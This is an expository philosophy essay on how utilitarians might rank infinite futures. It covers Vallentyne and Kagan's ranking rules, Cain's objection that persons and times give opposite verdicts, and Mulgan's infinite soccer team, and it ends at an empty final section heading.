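# Tim Mulgan's "Transcending the Infinite Utility Debate" and the ranking of infinite futures

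## The problem of infinite futures and Vallentyne and Kagan's ranking rules

In "Transcending the Infinite Utility Debate", Mulgan (2002) asks how utilitarians can call one possible future better than another when both last forever and contain infinite value. He examines ranking rules that the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed in 1997, and concludes that utilitarians do best to bypass the dispute over such rules.

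Total utilitarianism is the view that the better of two outcomes is the one with the greater sum of well-being. It is one of the finitely additive theories of value, which add up local values whenever there are finitely many of them. A location of value is anything a theory assigns local value to, such as a person, a time or a region of space. Total utilitarians usually have people in mind, but much of the early debate over infinite futures used times because they make the simplest examples.

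### Why the sum fails

Suppose that time comes in discrete steps and never ends. One future contains two units of well-being at every time, (2, 2, 2, …), and another contains one unit at every time, (1, 1, 1, …). Anyone who thinks that more well-being is better will want to prefer the first. But the running totals of the two futures, 2, 4, 6, … and 1, 2, 3, …, both grow past every finite number. Both sums are therefore infinite, and by ordinary arithmetic neither is larger than the other. Georg Cantor's theory of infinite numbers, in which some infinities are larger than others, doesn't help, because doubling one of his infinite numbers gives the same number.

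Nelson (1991), in *Utilitarian Eschatology*, raised this as an objection to utilitarianism. If every act open to an agent leads to the same infinite total, a utilitarian who compares totals has to call all the acts permissible, call none of them permissible, or give no answer. Nelson also drew the odd corollary that traditional utilitarianism, when applied, implies that all pleasure and pain must one day end or dwindle away. The totals can stay finite only in a future like that, and the dwindling has to be fast enough. For example, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … comes to 1, while 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit.

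Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004), in *Infinite Utilitarianism*, trace the problem to the economist Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and, among philosophers, to Krister Segerberg in 1976. Both predate Nelson, whom Landesman (1995), in *Infinite Utility and Temporal Neutrality*, credits with opening the subject. In Segerberg's example, retold in Askell's *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (2018), a firm that will exist forever must choose between a policy that earns 1 a year and one that earns 1,000,000 a year. The total profits are equally infinite, but, as Segerberg remarked, nobody needs to be an ideal board member to pick the right policy.

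### The catching-up rule

In 1993, Vallentyne proposed a solution for utilitarians, which Cain quotes in two parts in *Infinite Utility* (1995). First, an action produces more utility than an alternative if and only if there is some time after which its cumulative utility is always greater than the alternative's. Second, an action is permissible if and only if no alternative produces more utility in this sense. The first part is the catching-up rule. Cain goes on to object that a person-by-person comparison can reverse the proposal's results.

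By this rule (2, 2, 2, …) beats (1, 1, 1, …) at once, since its running total is ahead from the first time onwards. The rule also covers futures that start badly. Vallentyne's example sets an action that yields (1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, …) against an action that yields (3, 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, …):

| Running total up to time | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, …) | 1 | 4 | 12 | 20 | 22 | 36 |
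| (3, 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, …) | 3 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 21 | 28 |

After four times, the action with the slow start is eight units behind. It then gains one unit at each step, draws level at the twelfth time and is ahead at every later time, so it has the better consequences. If all the effects of both actions come to an end, the running totals eventually settle at the final totals, and the rule agrees with plain addition. A utilitarian can therefore treat the rule as an extension of the old theory.

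Landesman compares the rule to a race between Achilles and the tortoise on a circular track that they will lap for ever. Neither will ever finish, but someone who knows that Achilles has just taken the lead and will never lose it can still declare Achilles the winner. Landesman doubts Vallentyne's insistence that the rule defines *more* utility. Vallentyne had argued that a person who reads two books a day for ever reads more books than a person who reads one a day. Landesman replies that the faster reader might read only the odd-numbered books while the slower reader reads all of them, and then there is no good sense in which the faster reader has read more. Landesman advises utilitarians to say simply that actions whose good "always keeps ahead" are preferable. That seems right, and Vallentyne can accept it with little loss, but it shows that the rule is a new commitment that nobody can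 derive from the meaning of "sum".

Small changes in the rule's wording can change how it ranks futures. Economists had worked with a close relative of the rule since 1965, when Hiroshi Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker each published on the growth of economies without a final date. In their version, one future is at least as good as another if the lower limit of its running lead (its total so far minus the other's) is zero or more. Askell, borrowing a case from the economics literature, applies this to (1, 1, 1, 1, …) and (2, 0, 2, 0, …). The running lead of the alternating future is 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which never falls below zero, while that of the steady future is −1, 0, −1, 0, …, which keeps returning to −1. So the alternating future comes out strictly better, even though both futures contain two units in each successive pair of times. If the first time is removed, the steady future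 comes out strictly better instead. Vallentyne's 1993 wording avoids this but doesn't rank the pair, because the totals tie at every second time and neither future stays strictly ahead.

### From times to locations of any kind

In 1997 Vallentyne and Kagan reworked the proposal in three steps so that it applied to people or places as well as times. Bostrom restates these steps in simplified form in *Infinite Ethics* (2011).

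Vallentyne and Kagan call their first step the Basic Idea. If two worlds have exactly the same locations, and the first is better than the second relative to every finite set of those locations, then the first world is better. A finite set may contain a single location, so the first world must have more value at every location. Conversely, if it has more value at every location, it has a greater sum over every finite set. For a finitely additive theory, then, the Basic Idea amounts to Weak Pareto, which says that if two worlds have the same locations and every location has more value in the first, the first is better. This ranks (2, 2, 2, …) above (1, 1, 1, …) without using running totals or an order among the locations.

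The Basic Idea settles few other cases. Compare (2, 2, 2, 2, …) with (1, 3, 1, 1, …), where the ones continue forever. The Basic Idea does not apply because the world with the 3 is ahead at the second location, although losing one unit there seems minor compared with gaining one unit at every other location.

The second step, which Vallentyne and Kagan label SBI1 for "strengthened basic idea", deals with this by comparing the worlds over expanding finite sets of locations. The two worlds must again have exactly the same locations. The first world is better if every finite set of locations has a finite expansion such that the first world is better for all further finite expansions. In the example, (2, 2, 2, 2, …) leads by one unit at each location except the second, where it trails by one. Over a set of *n* locations, its lead is therefore *n* if the set leaves out the second location and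 *n* − 2 if the set includes it. Once a set has three members, the lead is at least one unit, and adding more members can't reverse it. Any finite set can be expanded to include at least three locations, so (2, 2, 2, 2, …) is better.

Lauwers and Vallentyne include a technical condition that Bostrom's wording leaves out. The first world must be ahead by at least some fixed positive number *k* in all the further expansions. One of their examples compares (1, 1, 1, 1, …) with (0, 3/2, 5/4, 9/8, …). The world of ones gains 1 at the first location and loses 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on at the rest. It is ahead on any finite set that includes the first location, but its lead shrinks towards zero as the set grows, because the losses add up to exactly 1. Without the condition about *k*, the world of ones would count as better. Lauwers and Vallentyne rank the two worlds as equally good.

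Lauwers and Vallentyne also prove that SBI1 is equivalent to a test that is much easier to use. The test compares the total gains across all locations in moving from one world to the other with the total losses. If the gains exceed the losses, the move is an improvement, and infinite gains outweigh any finite loss. If both are infinite, the test doesn't settle whether the move is an improvement. They reasonably recommend using this test instead of the "complex and arcane language" of finite expansions.

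The test shows where SBI1 fails to rank two worlds. Let an immortal person's days go (3, 2, 3, 2, …) in one world and (4, 0, 4, 0, …) in another. The first life is worse by one unit on every odd day and better by two units on every even day, so the gains and the losses are both infinite. Adding enough odd days to any finite set of days puts the second life ahead, and adding enough even days puts the first ahead.

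We can rank the two lives by adding up their well-being in day order. The running totals are 3, 5, 8, 10, 13, … and 4, 4, 8, 8, 12, …, so the life of threes and twos is ahead from the fourth day on, and the catching-up rule favours it. But that rule needs a first day. If the person has always existed, and the two lives are (… 3, 2, 3, 2, …) and (… 4, 0, 4, 0, …) without beginning or end, then both already contain infinite well-being by any given day.

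Vallentyne and Kagan's third step, SBI2, needs no first day and replaces finite sets with bounded regions. One world is better than another if any bounded region can be enlarged to a point after which that world stays ahead in every further bounded enlargement. In the example, a bounded region is an unbroken run of days. The life of threes and twos makes a net gain of one unit over any two neighbouring days. Its least favourable runs begin and end on days when the other life has a 4. In these runs its lead is −1 after one day, 0 after three and +1 after five. Any run of four days or more therefore favours the life of threes and twos, and the lead keeps growing.

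SBI2 applies only when the locations have what Vallentyne and Kagan call an "essential natural order". They suggest that regions of space and time arguably have one and that people do not. Lauwers and Vallentyne show why the restriction is needed with a case in which infinitely many people would each gain a unit and infinitely many would each lose one. If these people are listed as (1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, …), the running total stays above zero and the change looks like an improvement. If the same people are listed as (−1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, …), the running total stays below zero, and nothing about the people makes either list the correct one. *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* (2018) describes the approach that relies on order as *expansionism*, which compares infinite worlds by their totals in growing finite regions, and traces it to Vallentyne's rule and its successor.

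### The hotel and the clash with anonymity

Utilitarians have traditionally held that it does not matter who enjoys a given amount of well-being, or where. The formal version of this view is anonymity, the principle that rearranging the same values among locations makes a world neither better nor worse. Bostrom tests SBI2 against anonymity with a hotel that has infinitely many rooms and one guest in each. He compares a world where the guests' well-being, by room number, is (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, …) with one where it is (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, …). Under SBI2, the first world is better, since two rooms in three hold a happy guest instead of one in three. But each world contains infinitely many happy guests and infinitely many at zero, so the same guests can change one arrangement into the other by swapping rooms, with every room still full and nobody's well-being changed. SBI2 therefore implies that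 moving people around can improve the world without benefiting anyone.

Bostrom thinks that some utilitarians could accept this as a modest concession to the strangeness of infinity. Alternatively, he says, they could fall back on SBI1, which ignores order, but they would then lose the verdict on (3, 2, 3, 2, …) and (4, 0, 4, 0, …). Ignoring order does not by itself remove the preference for (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, …) over (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, …), though. If the rooms are the locations, SBI1 still ranks the first sequence higher, because it has more in every third room and never has less. The preference disappears only when the guests are the locations, since no guest gains or loses anything.

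Counting people does not end the conflict with anonymity either. Askell, adapting a case from the mathematician Joel David Hamkins and the philosopher Barbara Montero, imagines a population with one person for each whole number, positive, negative and zero, whose well-being equals that number: (…, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …). If everyone's well-being rises by one unit, Weak Pareto implies that the world has improved, because everyone is better off, but anonymity implies that it has not, because there is still exactly one person at each level. This cannot happen in a finite population, where a gain for everyone raises the total, so the new values cannot be a rearrangement of the old ones. Vallentyne grants in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001) that additive theories cannot keep both the preference for more at each location and indifference to infinite rearrangement.

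Most writers have given up indifference to rearrangements. Ng (1995), in *Infinite utility and Van Liedekerke's impossibility*, argued that a utilitarian need only accept that *finite* rearrangements leave value unchanged. This restricted principle cannot conflict with Weak Pareto. When finitely many locations trade values, their total stays the same, so if one gains, another loses, and neither world has more value at every location. The swap in Bostrom's hotel involves infinitely many guests, so Ng's principle does not apply to it. Ng restricted the principle because each exchange makes a difference of zero, but infinitely many zeros need not add up to zero. Askell doubts that this reasoning fits the rearrangements that caused the problem.

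Finite anonymity may also be too weak. Askell reports an example from the economist Luc Lauwers, a rule that values a stream only by the limit of its even-numbered entries. The rule gives (0, 1, 0, 1, …) and (5, 1, 5, 1, …) the same value of 1. It is hardly impartial, since it ignores half of all locations, but it satisfies Ng's condition because a finite reshuffle never changes a limit. Lauwers proposed a stronger condition, that a stream's value should stay the same when we cut it into blocks of equal finite length and rearrange the entries within every block at once. This condition is also compatible with preferring more at each location.

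Lauwers and Vallentyne make a better case for keeping Weak Pareto by deriving it from weaker assumptions. If everyone starts at zero and one person gains a unit, the sums are finite, 1 against 0, so the world has improved. If everyone else then gains a unit too, nobody has lost, so the result is at least as good as before. A world of ones is therefore better than a world of zeros. Finally, they assume that a ranking of two worlds depends only on the differences between them at each location, so adding the same values to both worlds never changes it. It follows that a gain of one unit for everyone is an improvement from any starting point, including the whole-number population. Lauwers and Vallentyne admit that an opponent can consistently reject this last assumption. But for someone who already adds up gains and losses in the finite case, it is hard to see what else a ranking could depend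 on.

### What the rules leave out

Even if a utilitarian accepts all this, including the essential natural order, many pairs of worlds remain unranked. All three principles as stated require the two worlds to have exactly the same locations; Vallentyne and Kagan have a further extension that covers some, but not all, of the remaining cases. Their rules also give no result when a single location has infinite value. Even some simple sequences can't be ranked, such as Askell's example of (1, 3, 0, 1, 3, 0, …) and (2, 0, 2, 2, 0, 2, …). The first world's running lead over the second repeats −1, 2, 0 for ever, so neither world stays ahead. Vallentyne and Kagan's principles state only when one world is *better*, so they don't imply that these two are equally good, even though each provides four units in every three steps.

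As Askell recounts, Lauwers and the economist William Zame proved independently that nobody can explicitly describe a ranking of infinite streams that is complete, counts any gain without a loss as an improvement, and is indifferent to finite rearrangement. Any explicit rule that meets the last two conditions will therefore leave some streams unranked. Complete rankings that meet them do exist, but the proof depends on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians show that an object exists without constructing it. A ranking that no one can write down would be little help in deciding what to do. The theorems concern streams of generations ordered in time, and Askell thinks that they may carry over to populations of people.

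Bostrom's other complaint would apply even if the ranking were complete. Ranking worlds from worst to best doesn't show how much better one is than another, and people need to know this when they are unsure what their actions will bring about. In Bostrom's example, act A is certain to produce the world (1, 2, 7, 4, 5, 10, 7, 8, 13, …). Act B produces (4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, …) with probability *p* and (1, 1, 1, …) otherwise. SBI2 ranks (4, 5, 6, …) best, A's world second and (1, 1, 1, …) worst, but how large *p* must be for B to be the better choice depends on how far apart the worlds are in value. If their values were 10, 8 and 0, in that order, *p* would have to exceed 0.8. If they were 10, 2 and 0, with the same ranking, *p* would only have to exceed 0.2.

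John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive numerical values from a person's choices among gambles, which is a standard way around this problem for a single person's preferences. Bostrom points out that the utilitarian can't use this method here, because it presupposes a ranking of gambles between worlds, which the utilitarian lacks.

Arntzenius (2014) proposes applying Vallentyne and Kagan's kind of comparison to expected utilities from the start. In Bostrom's case, one can take the expected value of each act at each time and then use SBI1. With *p* at 0.99, act B has an expected value of 0.99*n* + 2.98 at time *n*, while act A yields *n* at two times out of three and *n* + 4 at every third. After time 298, act A is ahead at every step, by a margin that grows without limit. The same eventually happens for any *p* below 1, so A is the better choice unless B is certain to succeed.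 Many people would find that hard to accept, given a 99 per cent chance of the best world on offer, but the ranking of worlds alone could not provide an answer at all. Other proposals assign numerical values to the worlds themselves. *Evaluating the Infinite* takes these values from the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinitely large ones.

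## Cain's objection: better for every person, worse at every time

The ranking rules compare worlds location by location, but Vallentyne and Kagan leave open what the locations are. Cain's *Infinite Utility* (1995) shows that the choice matters, because comparing two acts time by time can give the opposite result to comparing them person by person. Cain was objecting to Vallentyne's 1993 catching-up rule, which adds up utility in order of time, two years before Vallentyne and Kagan's joint paper appeared.

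In a finite world the two methods always agree. Askell gives the example of five people who are born on the same day and enjoy 10 units of well-being a year for 50 years. The total is 2,500 whether we add 50 units for each of the 50 years or 500 units for each of the five people. In an infinite world the methods can disagree, so a theory must specify which kind of location it treats as basic when it compares worlds. The catching-up rule treats times as basic. The 1997 principles are not committed to times, but they still face the problem, because the same principle can rank two worlds one way when applied to times and the opposite way when applied to persons.

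### The sphere of suffering

Cain first imagines an infinite universe with infinitely many immortal people, each at a fixed place, and only finitely many in any finite volume. Nobody else will ever exist. Each of two acts would create a sphere whose diameter starts at one foot and grows by a foot every year. Under the first act, everyone inside the sphere suffers at a fixed rate and everyone outside is happy at a fixed rate. Under the second, the people inside are happy and the people outside suffer.

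The sphere eventually reaches everyone. Its surface moves outwards by six inches a year, so a person one mile from the centre has 10,559 years before it arrives. Under the first act, this person is happy for those years and then suffers for ever. The second act reverses the order. Cain thinks we should clearly prefer the second act.

The catching-up rule ranks the first act higher. At any date the sphere contains finitely many people, while infinitely many are outside. The running total is therefore infinitely positive at every date if the people outside are happy, and infinitely negative if they suffer. There is no date by which the sphere has reached everyone, so the comparison never reflects the suffering that awaits them all. Cain points out that Jeremy Bentham's method, which adds up each person's pleasures and pains before adding across people, would favour the second act.

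Vallentyne and Kagan's later principles don't favor the first act, but only because they don't cover the case. They require a finite value at each location, and here each life and each time has infinite value. Bounded regions of space and time have finite values, but a wide, brief region lies mostly outside the sphere, while a narrow, long-lasting one lies mostly inside it. Any region can be enlarged in either way, so SBI2 doesn't rank the acts.

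### The headache case

Cain's second example has no immortals and only finitely many people at any time. The world starts with one person, its population triples at the end of every month, and everyone lives for 80 years and one month. A month with a headache counts as −1 and a month without one as +1. In the long headache option, people are free of pain for their first month and have a headache for the remaining 960, so each life totals 1 − 960 = −959. In the short headache option, people have a headache only in their first month, so each life totals 960 − 1 = 959.

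The short headache is better for everyone, but its monthly totals begin like this:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in their first month (−1 each) | 1 | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Older people (+1 each) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Well-being in the month | −1 | −1 | −3 | −9 |
| Running total | −1 | −2 | −5 | −14 |

The long headache has the same figures with the signs reversed. Since the population keeps tripling, at least two people in three are always in their first month, so the long headache's running total stays higher. After a year the totals are −88,574 for the short headache and 88,574 for the long one. The catching-up rule therefore implies that we should choose the long headache, which gives everyone 80 years of pain.

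This happens because births never stop. Every headache is followed by 960 good months, but during those months a larger group of newcomers has its headaches. If births stopped after the fourth month, the 27 people alive would eventually bring the total from −14 to 27 × 959 = 25,893, and the rule would give the same ranking as the person-by-person comparison.

Suppose the same people will exist under both options. All the local values are finite, so Vallentyne and Kagan's Basic Idea applies. If persons are the locations, the short headache is better, because each person has a value of 959 rather than −959. If months are the locations, the long headache is better, because it has more value in every month. The Basic Idea, which here amounts to Weak Pareto, is the weakest of their principles. Strengthening it can't remove the conflict, so a utilitarian has to give up Weak Pareto either for persons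 or for times.

The same conflict can arise when the population stays small. Jonsson (2021), in *Infinite utility: counterparts and ultimate locations*, describes a world called Ordeal, in which one person is born in each period and lives for two periods. The first person's life goes (−2, 4), the second's (−8, 16), the third's (−32, 64), and so on. Everyone has a life worth living, but the totals for successive periods are −2, −4, −16, −64, and so on. The pains and pleasures have to grow here instead of the population, because each person's good period must outweigh their bad one, and the next person's bad period must outweigh that good one.

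Askell shows that the conflict remains even if there are limits on population and on how well or badly a life can go. In one example, there is an endless supply of frozen embryos, all of which will become people sooner or later. One policy creates three people per generation, each with one unit of well-being. The other creates one person per generation, with two units. Every generation has more well-being under the first policy, three units against two, but every person has more under the second. The example works only if people would be the same individuals if they were born at another time.

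### Persons first, and the problem of simultaneity

Cain is not inclined to accept utilitarianism, but he suggests a utilitarian might respond that if one act maximizes utility for each individual, it is the better act. When comparing individuals favors neither act, the utilitarian might still be able to apply Vallentyne's rule in some cases. Cain returns to the growing sphere, but now fills the universe with mortals who live for exactly 80 years, with infinitely many alive at every instant. Whether the suffering is inside or outside the sphere, infinitely many people will have good lives and infinitely many will have bad ones. It then seems preferable, at least at first glance, to keep the suffering inside the sphere, where there are only finitely many people at any instant.

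Adding up utility in chronological order raises a further difficulty. According to relativity, observers moving relative to one another can disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. Cain imagines two endless series of events, C and D. Each C event is worth 1, the first D event is worth −½, and each later D event is worth −1. One act brings about both series, and the alternative prevents both. In one frame of reference, each C event happens at the same time as the D event of the same number. In another, the first D event happens alone, and each C event coincides with the next D event.

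| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the first frame | C1, D1 | C2, D2 | C3, D3 | C4, D4 |
| Running total | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Events in the second frame | D1 | C1, D2 | C2, D3 | C3, D4 |
| Running total | −½ | −½ | −½ | −½ |

The catching-up rule ranks the act above its alternative in the first frame and below it in the second. Cain tentatively suggests using the rule only when every frame gives the same result.

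In *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*, Wilkinson argues that this restriction would leave too many ordinary choices undecided. In one example, a civilisation on the planet Erid lasts for ever and produces well-being at a steady rate. A spacecraft can either visit the planet, which would set it drifting slightly, or pass by and leave it undisturbed. Nobody would be better or worse off either way. An expansionist, who adds up value over growing regions, will rank the undisturbed planet higher in one frame and the drifting planet higher in another. If all frames must agree, the two futures are incomparable, although it seems obvious that they are equally good.

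Wilkinson's solution starts from proper time, the time a clock would record while travelling between two events at constant velocity. All observers agree on proper time and on the corresponding measure of distance. But the set of points within a fixed proper time or distance of a given point has infinite volume, so it can contain infinite value. Wilkinson therefore uses only sequences of regions that each have a finite volume within the part of the future the agent can affect. Relativity thus seems to be a technical problem for time-based theories rather than a fatal one. Adding up well-being within each life avoids the problem, because observers agree on the order of events in a single life.

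### Persons, times or people at times

In his 1995 reply to Cain, Vallentyne accepted that Cain had an important point but denied that it made the core idea of the catching-up rule less plausible than a plain comparison of totals. That is a fair defence, since a plain comparison can't even rank a world with two units at every time above a world with one. Jonsson reports that Vallentyne also agreed that persons fit the spirit of traditional utilitarianism better than times do. But he warned against ranking worlds simply by how well off individuals are, because the world with the lower level might contain everyone from the other world plus a hundred clones of each.

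In *Infinite aggregation*, Wilkinson (2020) draws the opposite conclusion to Cain's and gives up the Pareto principle for persons. This principle is slightly stronger than Weak Pareto. Under it, two worlds containing the same people are equally good if everyone fares equally well in both, and one is better if someone fares better in it and nobody fares worse. Wilkinson argues that this principle, together with plausible assumptions, prevents us from comparing many ordinary outcomes.

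The example is an endless line of people, in which either every second person or every fifth person will be killed. It is surely better to kill every fifth. But the people at places 5, 15, 25, … would survive only if every second person is killed, and those at places 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, … would survive only if every fifth is killed. Both groups are infinite, so they could exchange places. In a simplified form, Wilkinson's argument then goes as follows:

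1. After the exchange, killing every second person gives each individual the same fate as killing every fifth did before. Killing every fifth now gives each individual the same fate as killing every second did before.
2. By the Pareto principle for persons, the options matched in this way are equally good.
3. If killing every fifth person is better before the exchange, it is also better afterwards, because only the identities of the people at each place have changed.
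4. Killing every fifth before the exchange is then better than killing every second before it, which is as good as killing every fifth afterwards. That in turn is better than killing every second afterwards, which is as good as killing every fifth before the exchange. The option we started with would be better than itself.

The same reasoning rules out the opposite ranking. The options can't be equally good either. If the fifth person stays in place while everyone else in the two groups moves, killing every second person after the exchange is better for the fifth person than killing every fifth person before it, and equally good for everyone else. If the two options were equally good in each line-up, an option would again be better than itself. So the two options must be incomparable. Wilkinson adapted this reasoning from Askell, who accepts the incomparability and keeps the Pareto principle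 for persons.

The argument also causes trouble for Cain's compromise. Suppose the line extends through time, with one person in each period. In both line-ups, the catching-up rule ranks killing every fifth person above killing every second. Applying the Pareto principle for persons across the line-ups, with the fifth person left in place, then makes the rankings circular. A defender of the compromise could refuse to use the catching-up rule here, but then the compromise would not settle whether to kill every second person or every fifth.

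Wilkinson admits that a theory based on positions in space and time gives counterintuitive verdicts in cases like Cain's, but regards this as less bad than widespread incomparability. The problem may be avoidable in the headache case. Wilkinson's paper on relativity allows us to treat an entire life as one event at the time and place of birth. The short headache then produces 959 units in the first month, 2 × 959 in the second and 6 × 959 in the third, and does better in every month. Askell's embryo case remains a problem because its two policies place the same people at different times.

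Jonsson develops a related idea in which the basic locations are "people at times". A person at a time is whoever is born at that time, not a particular individual. In Ordeal, every such person has a life worth living, so this view avoids Cain's objection to times. It also ranks futures that contain different people. Suppose that conserving a resource yields lifetime well-being of (2, 2, 2, 2, …) for successive people, while depleting it yields (3, 3, 1, 1, …). The choice also affects who will be born, so the two futures have nobody in common. If the locations are persons, the 1997 principles don't rank the two futures, because the locations differ and people have no natural order. Assigning zero to people who never exist doesn't help, because infinitely many people then gain and infinitely many lose. If the locations are people at times, conservation is one unit better at every location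 except the first two, and SBI1 ranks it higher.

Jonsson bases this on Derek Parfit's No Difference View, quoted in Mulgan's formulation, which says that it should make no moral difference whether a choice affects who will exist. The setting is very simple, with one person born in each period and the same birth times in every future. Jonsson leaves for later work the case where someone is born a second earlier in one future than in another.

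Comparing futures by people at times can also conflict with comparing them by persons. Jonsson takes another of Askell's frozen-embryo cases, in which one person at a time lives on an island. In one future, conditions are good in every second period and the embryos are thawed in numerical order, so the even-numbered people have good lives. In the other, conditions are good only in every fourth period. The infinitely many good periods are still enough for all the even-numbered people and person 1. If the embryos are thawed in a suitable order, person 1 is better off in the second future and nobody is worse off. But whoever is born in periods 2, 6, 10, … is worse off, and nobody born in any other period is better off, so the first future ranks higher when the comparison is by people at times.

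Jonsson replies that the Pareto principle for persons makes the order of thawing matter even when conditions on the island stay the same, since a new order can benefit one person without making anyone else worse off. This is awkward for critics who reject other theories for depending on order. But these critics can answer that they care about order only because it changes how well particular people's lives go. Jonsson's reply shows how strange infinite populations are, but not that a benefit to person 1 should count for nothing.

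The difficulty with persons reappears in *Evaluating the Infinite*, Toby Ord's 2025 proposal to measure infinite value with hyperreal numbers. Ord applies the method to well-being spread through space, though even there it needs a privileged starting point, which our universe is not thought to have. He cannot see how to apply it to an infinite set of persons. The method also assigns infinite value to a gamble whose every prize is finite, which violates the principle that a gamble is never worth more than every one of its possible outcomes. Ord supports giving up this principle on the grounds that Cain showed similar dominance arguments to fail in infinite cases. Cain's examples do show that dominance for persons and dominance for times can't both hold, but a utilitarian who gives up one of these could still accept the principle about gambles.

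## Mulgan's argument: fix what bears value, then by-pass the debate

Cain showed that one act can be better than another for every person and worse at every time, so a utilitarian has to decide what bears value before applying any ranking rule. Lauwers and Vallentyne cite two analyses that stress this, Vallentyne's 1995 reply to Cain and Mulgan's 2002 article. They also take from Mulgan their treatment of the infinite soccer team, an example in which the choice of what bears value changes the verdict. Mulgan goes further and concludes that utilitarians should by-pass the debate. The article's abstract states this conclusion without the reasons for it, so an account of them has to rely on later authors' reports and is partly a reconstruction.

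### The infinite soccer team

Joel David Hamkins and Barbara Montero introduced the team in *With Infinite Utility, More Needn't Be Better* (2000). The team has infinitely many players, who are all on the field at once and are each equally good in every position. Their talents are (…, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …), like the levels of well-being in Askell's whole-number population. A trainer can raise everyone's talent by one unit. Should the coach hire the trainer?

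Weak Pareto again seems to favour the change. Hamkins and Montero think the training would achieve nothing, because they hold that the pattern of value matters, not which location has which value.

This rests on Isomorphism, the principle that any world is exactly as good as an isomorphic copy of it. Two worlds are isomorphic if we can pair their locations one to one, with none left over, so that paired locations have the same value. If the locations have a natural structure, the pairing must also preserve it. For instance, if one time is a year earlier than another, its partner must be a year earlier than the other's partner. People have no such structure, so any one-to-one pairing of them will do, and Isomorphism implies anonymity.

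The analysis that Lauwers and Vallentyne credit to Mulgan turns on whether the players are the basic locations at all. Lauwers and Vallentyne think it more plausible to judge a team by the talent it has in each position. The difference matters once players can move:

| Position | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talent at the start | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Everyone trains and stays put | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
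| Everyone trains and moves up one position | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Nobody trains and everyone moves down one position | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If everyone trains and then moves up, every player is one unit better and every position is as good as before. Lauwers and Vallentyne agree that this team has not improved. But if positions are the basic locations, this is no objection to Weak Pareto, because Weak Pareto applies only when every basic location gains. If everyone trains and stays put, every position gains a unit. Weak Pareto then implies that the team is better and Isomorphism implies that it isn't, so there is a real disagreement only about this version of the case.

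Lauwers and Vallentyne don't discuss the last row of the table, but it follows from the same numbers. A coach who counts positions doesn't need the trainer, because moving everyone down one position adds a unit at every position, although nobody plays any better. The same thing happens in Bostrom's hotel, and it is a drawback of treating positions as basic. This drawback may be tolerable for a soccer team but would be much harder to accept for a population, and Lauwers and Vallentyne regard people as the most natural basic locations in moral theory.

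### Does the team improve when every position does?

Lauwers and Vallentyne argue that it does, because their derivation of Weak Pareto works for basic locations of any kind. Its three assumptions are *Sum* (worlds with finite totals are ranked by those totals), *Loose Pareto* (a change that makes no location worse leaves the world at least as good) and *Zero Independence* (adding the same values to two worlds never changes their ranking). Hamkins and Montero accept the first two.

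Sum needs care when the locations have no natural order, because a total then exists only if every order of addition gives the same finite result. The series 1/2 − 1/3 + 1/4 − 1/5 + … comes to about 0.307 in the order written, but it grows without limit if we take more and more of the positive terms before each negative one. Since people have no natural order, this series has no total for a population of people.

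The argument starts with a team of beginners:

| Team | Talent by position |
|---|---|
| B | …, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, … |
| B′ | …, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, … |
| B″ | …, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, … |
| B* | …, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, … |

A trainer improves one position in B to produce B′, which is better than B by Sum. The trainer then improves all the other positions to produce B″, which is at least as good as B′ by Loose Pareto. B″ is therefore better than B, and Isomorphism doesn't contradict this because no pairing can match ones with zeros.

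The trainer returns and gives the middle position a second unit, which produces B*. The same training turned B into B′, but Sum can't compare B* with B″, because both totals are infinite. Zero Independence can rank them. B′ is better than B, and adding one unit at every position turns B into B″ and B′ into B*, so Zero Independence implies that B* is better than B″.

Similarly, adding the soccer team's original talents to B and B″ shows that the trained team is better than the untrained one, so Isomorphism is false. The three principles imply that a world is better if even one location gains and none loses, which is stronger than Weak Pareto.

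To keep Isomorphism, Hamkins and Montero have to reject Zero Independence. Lauwers and Vallentyne defend Zero Independence by appealing to the role of gains and losses in finite cases. They also argue that it doesn't matter where we put the zero on a location's scale. If someone has 10 units in one world and 5 in the other, we could relabel these as 7 and 2 without affecting the comparison. If well-being has no natural zero point, a ranking that depended on such labels would be arbitrary.

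Isomorphism also has an awkward consequence. Suppose one world contains infinitely many people with one unit each, and a second contains all of them plus infinitely many others with one unit each. We can pair off the two populations one to one, so Isomorphism makes the worlds equally good, although the second contains everything of value in the first and a great deal more.

The soccer team example shows that a pairing alone proves little. If we pair each position in the trained team with the next one up in the untrained team, the talents are equal. If we pair each position with itself, the trained team is ahead everywhere, but if we pair it with the one two places up, the trained team is behind everywhere. Hamkins and Montero could reply that a draw is fair when different pairings give different results. I think most additive theorists would say it is better to ask which pairing matches each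 location with itself, and we can't answer that until we know what the locations are.

For endless futures, the choice of location can remove the conflict between Isomorphism and Weak Pareto. A future that starts now has a first day, and every later day lies at a fixed distance from it, so a pairing of days that respects this structure must pair each day with itself. Someone who treats times as basic can therefore accept both principles when comparing such futures. The principles clash if persons are basic, or if time has no beginning.

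### Days, persons and Methuselah

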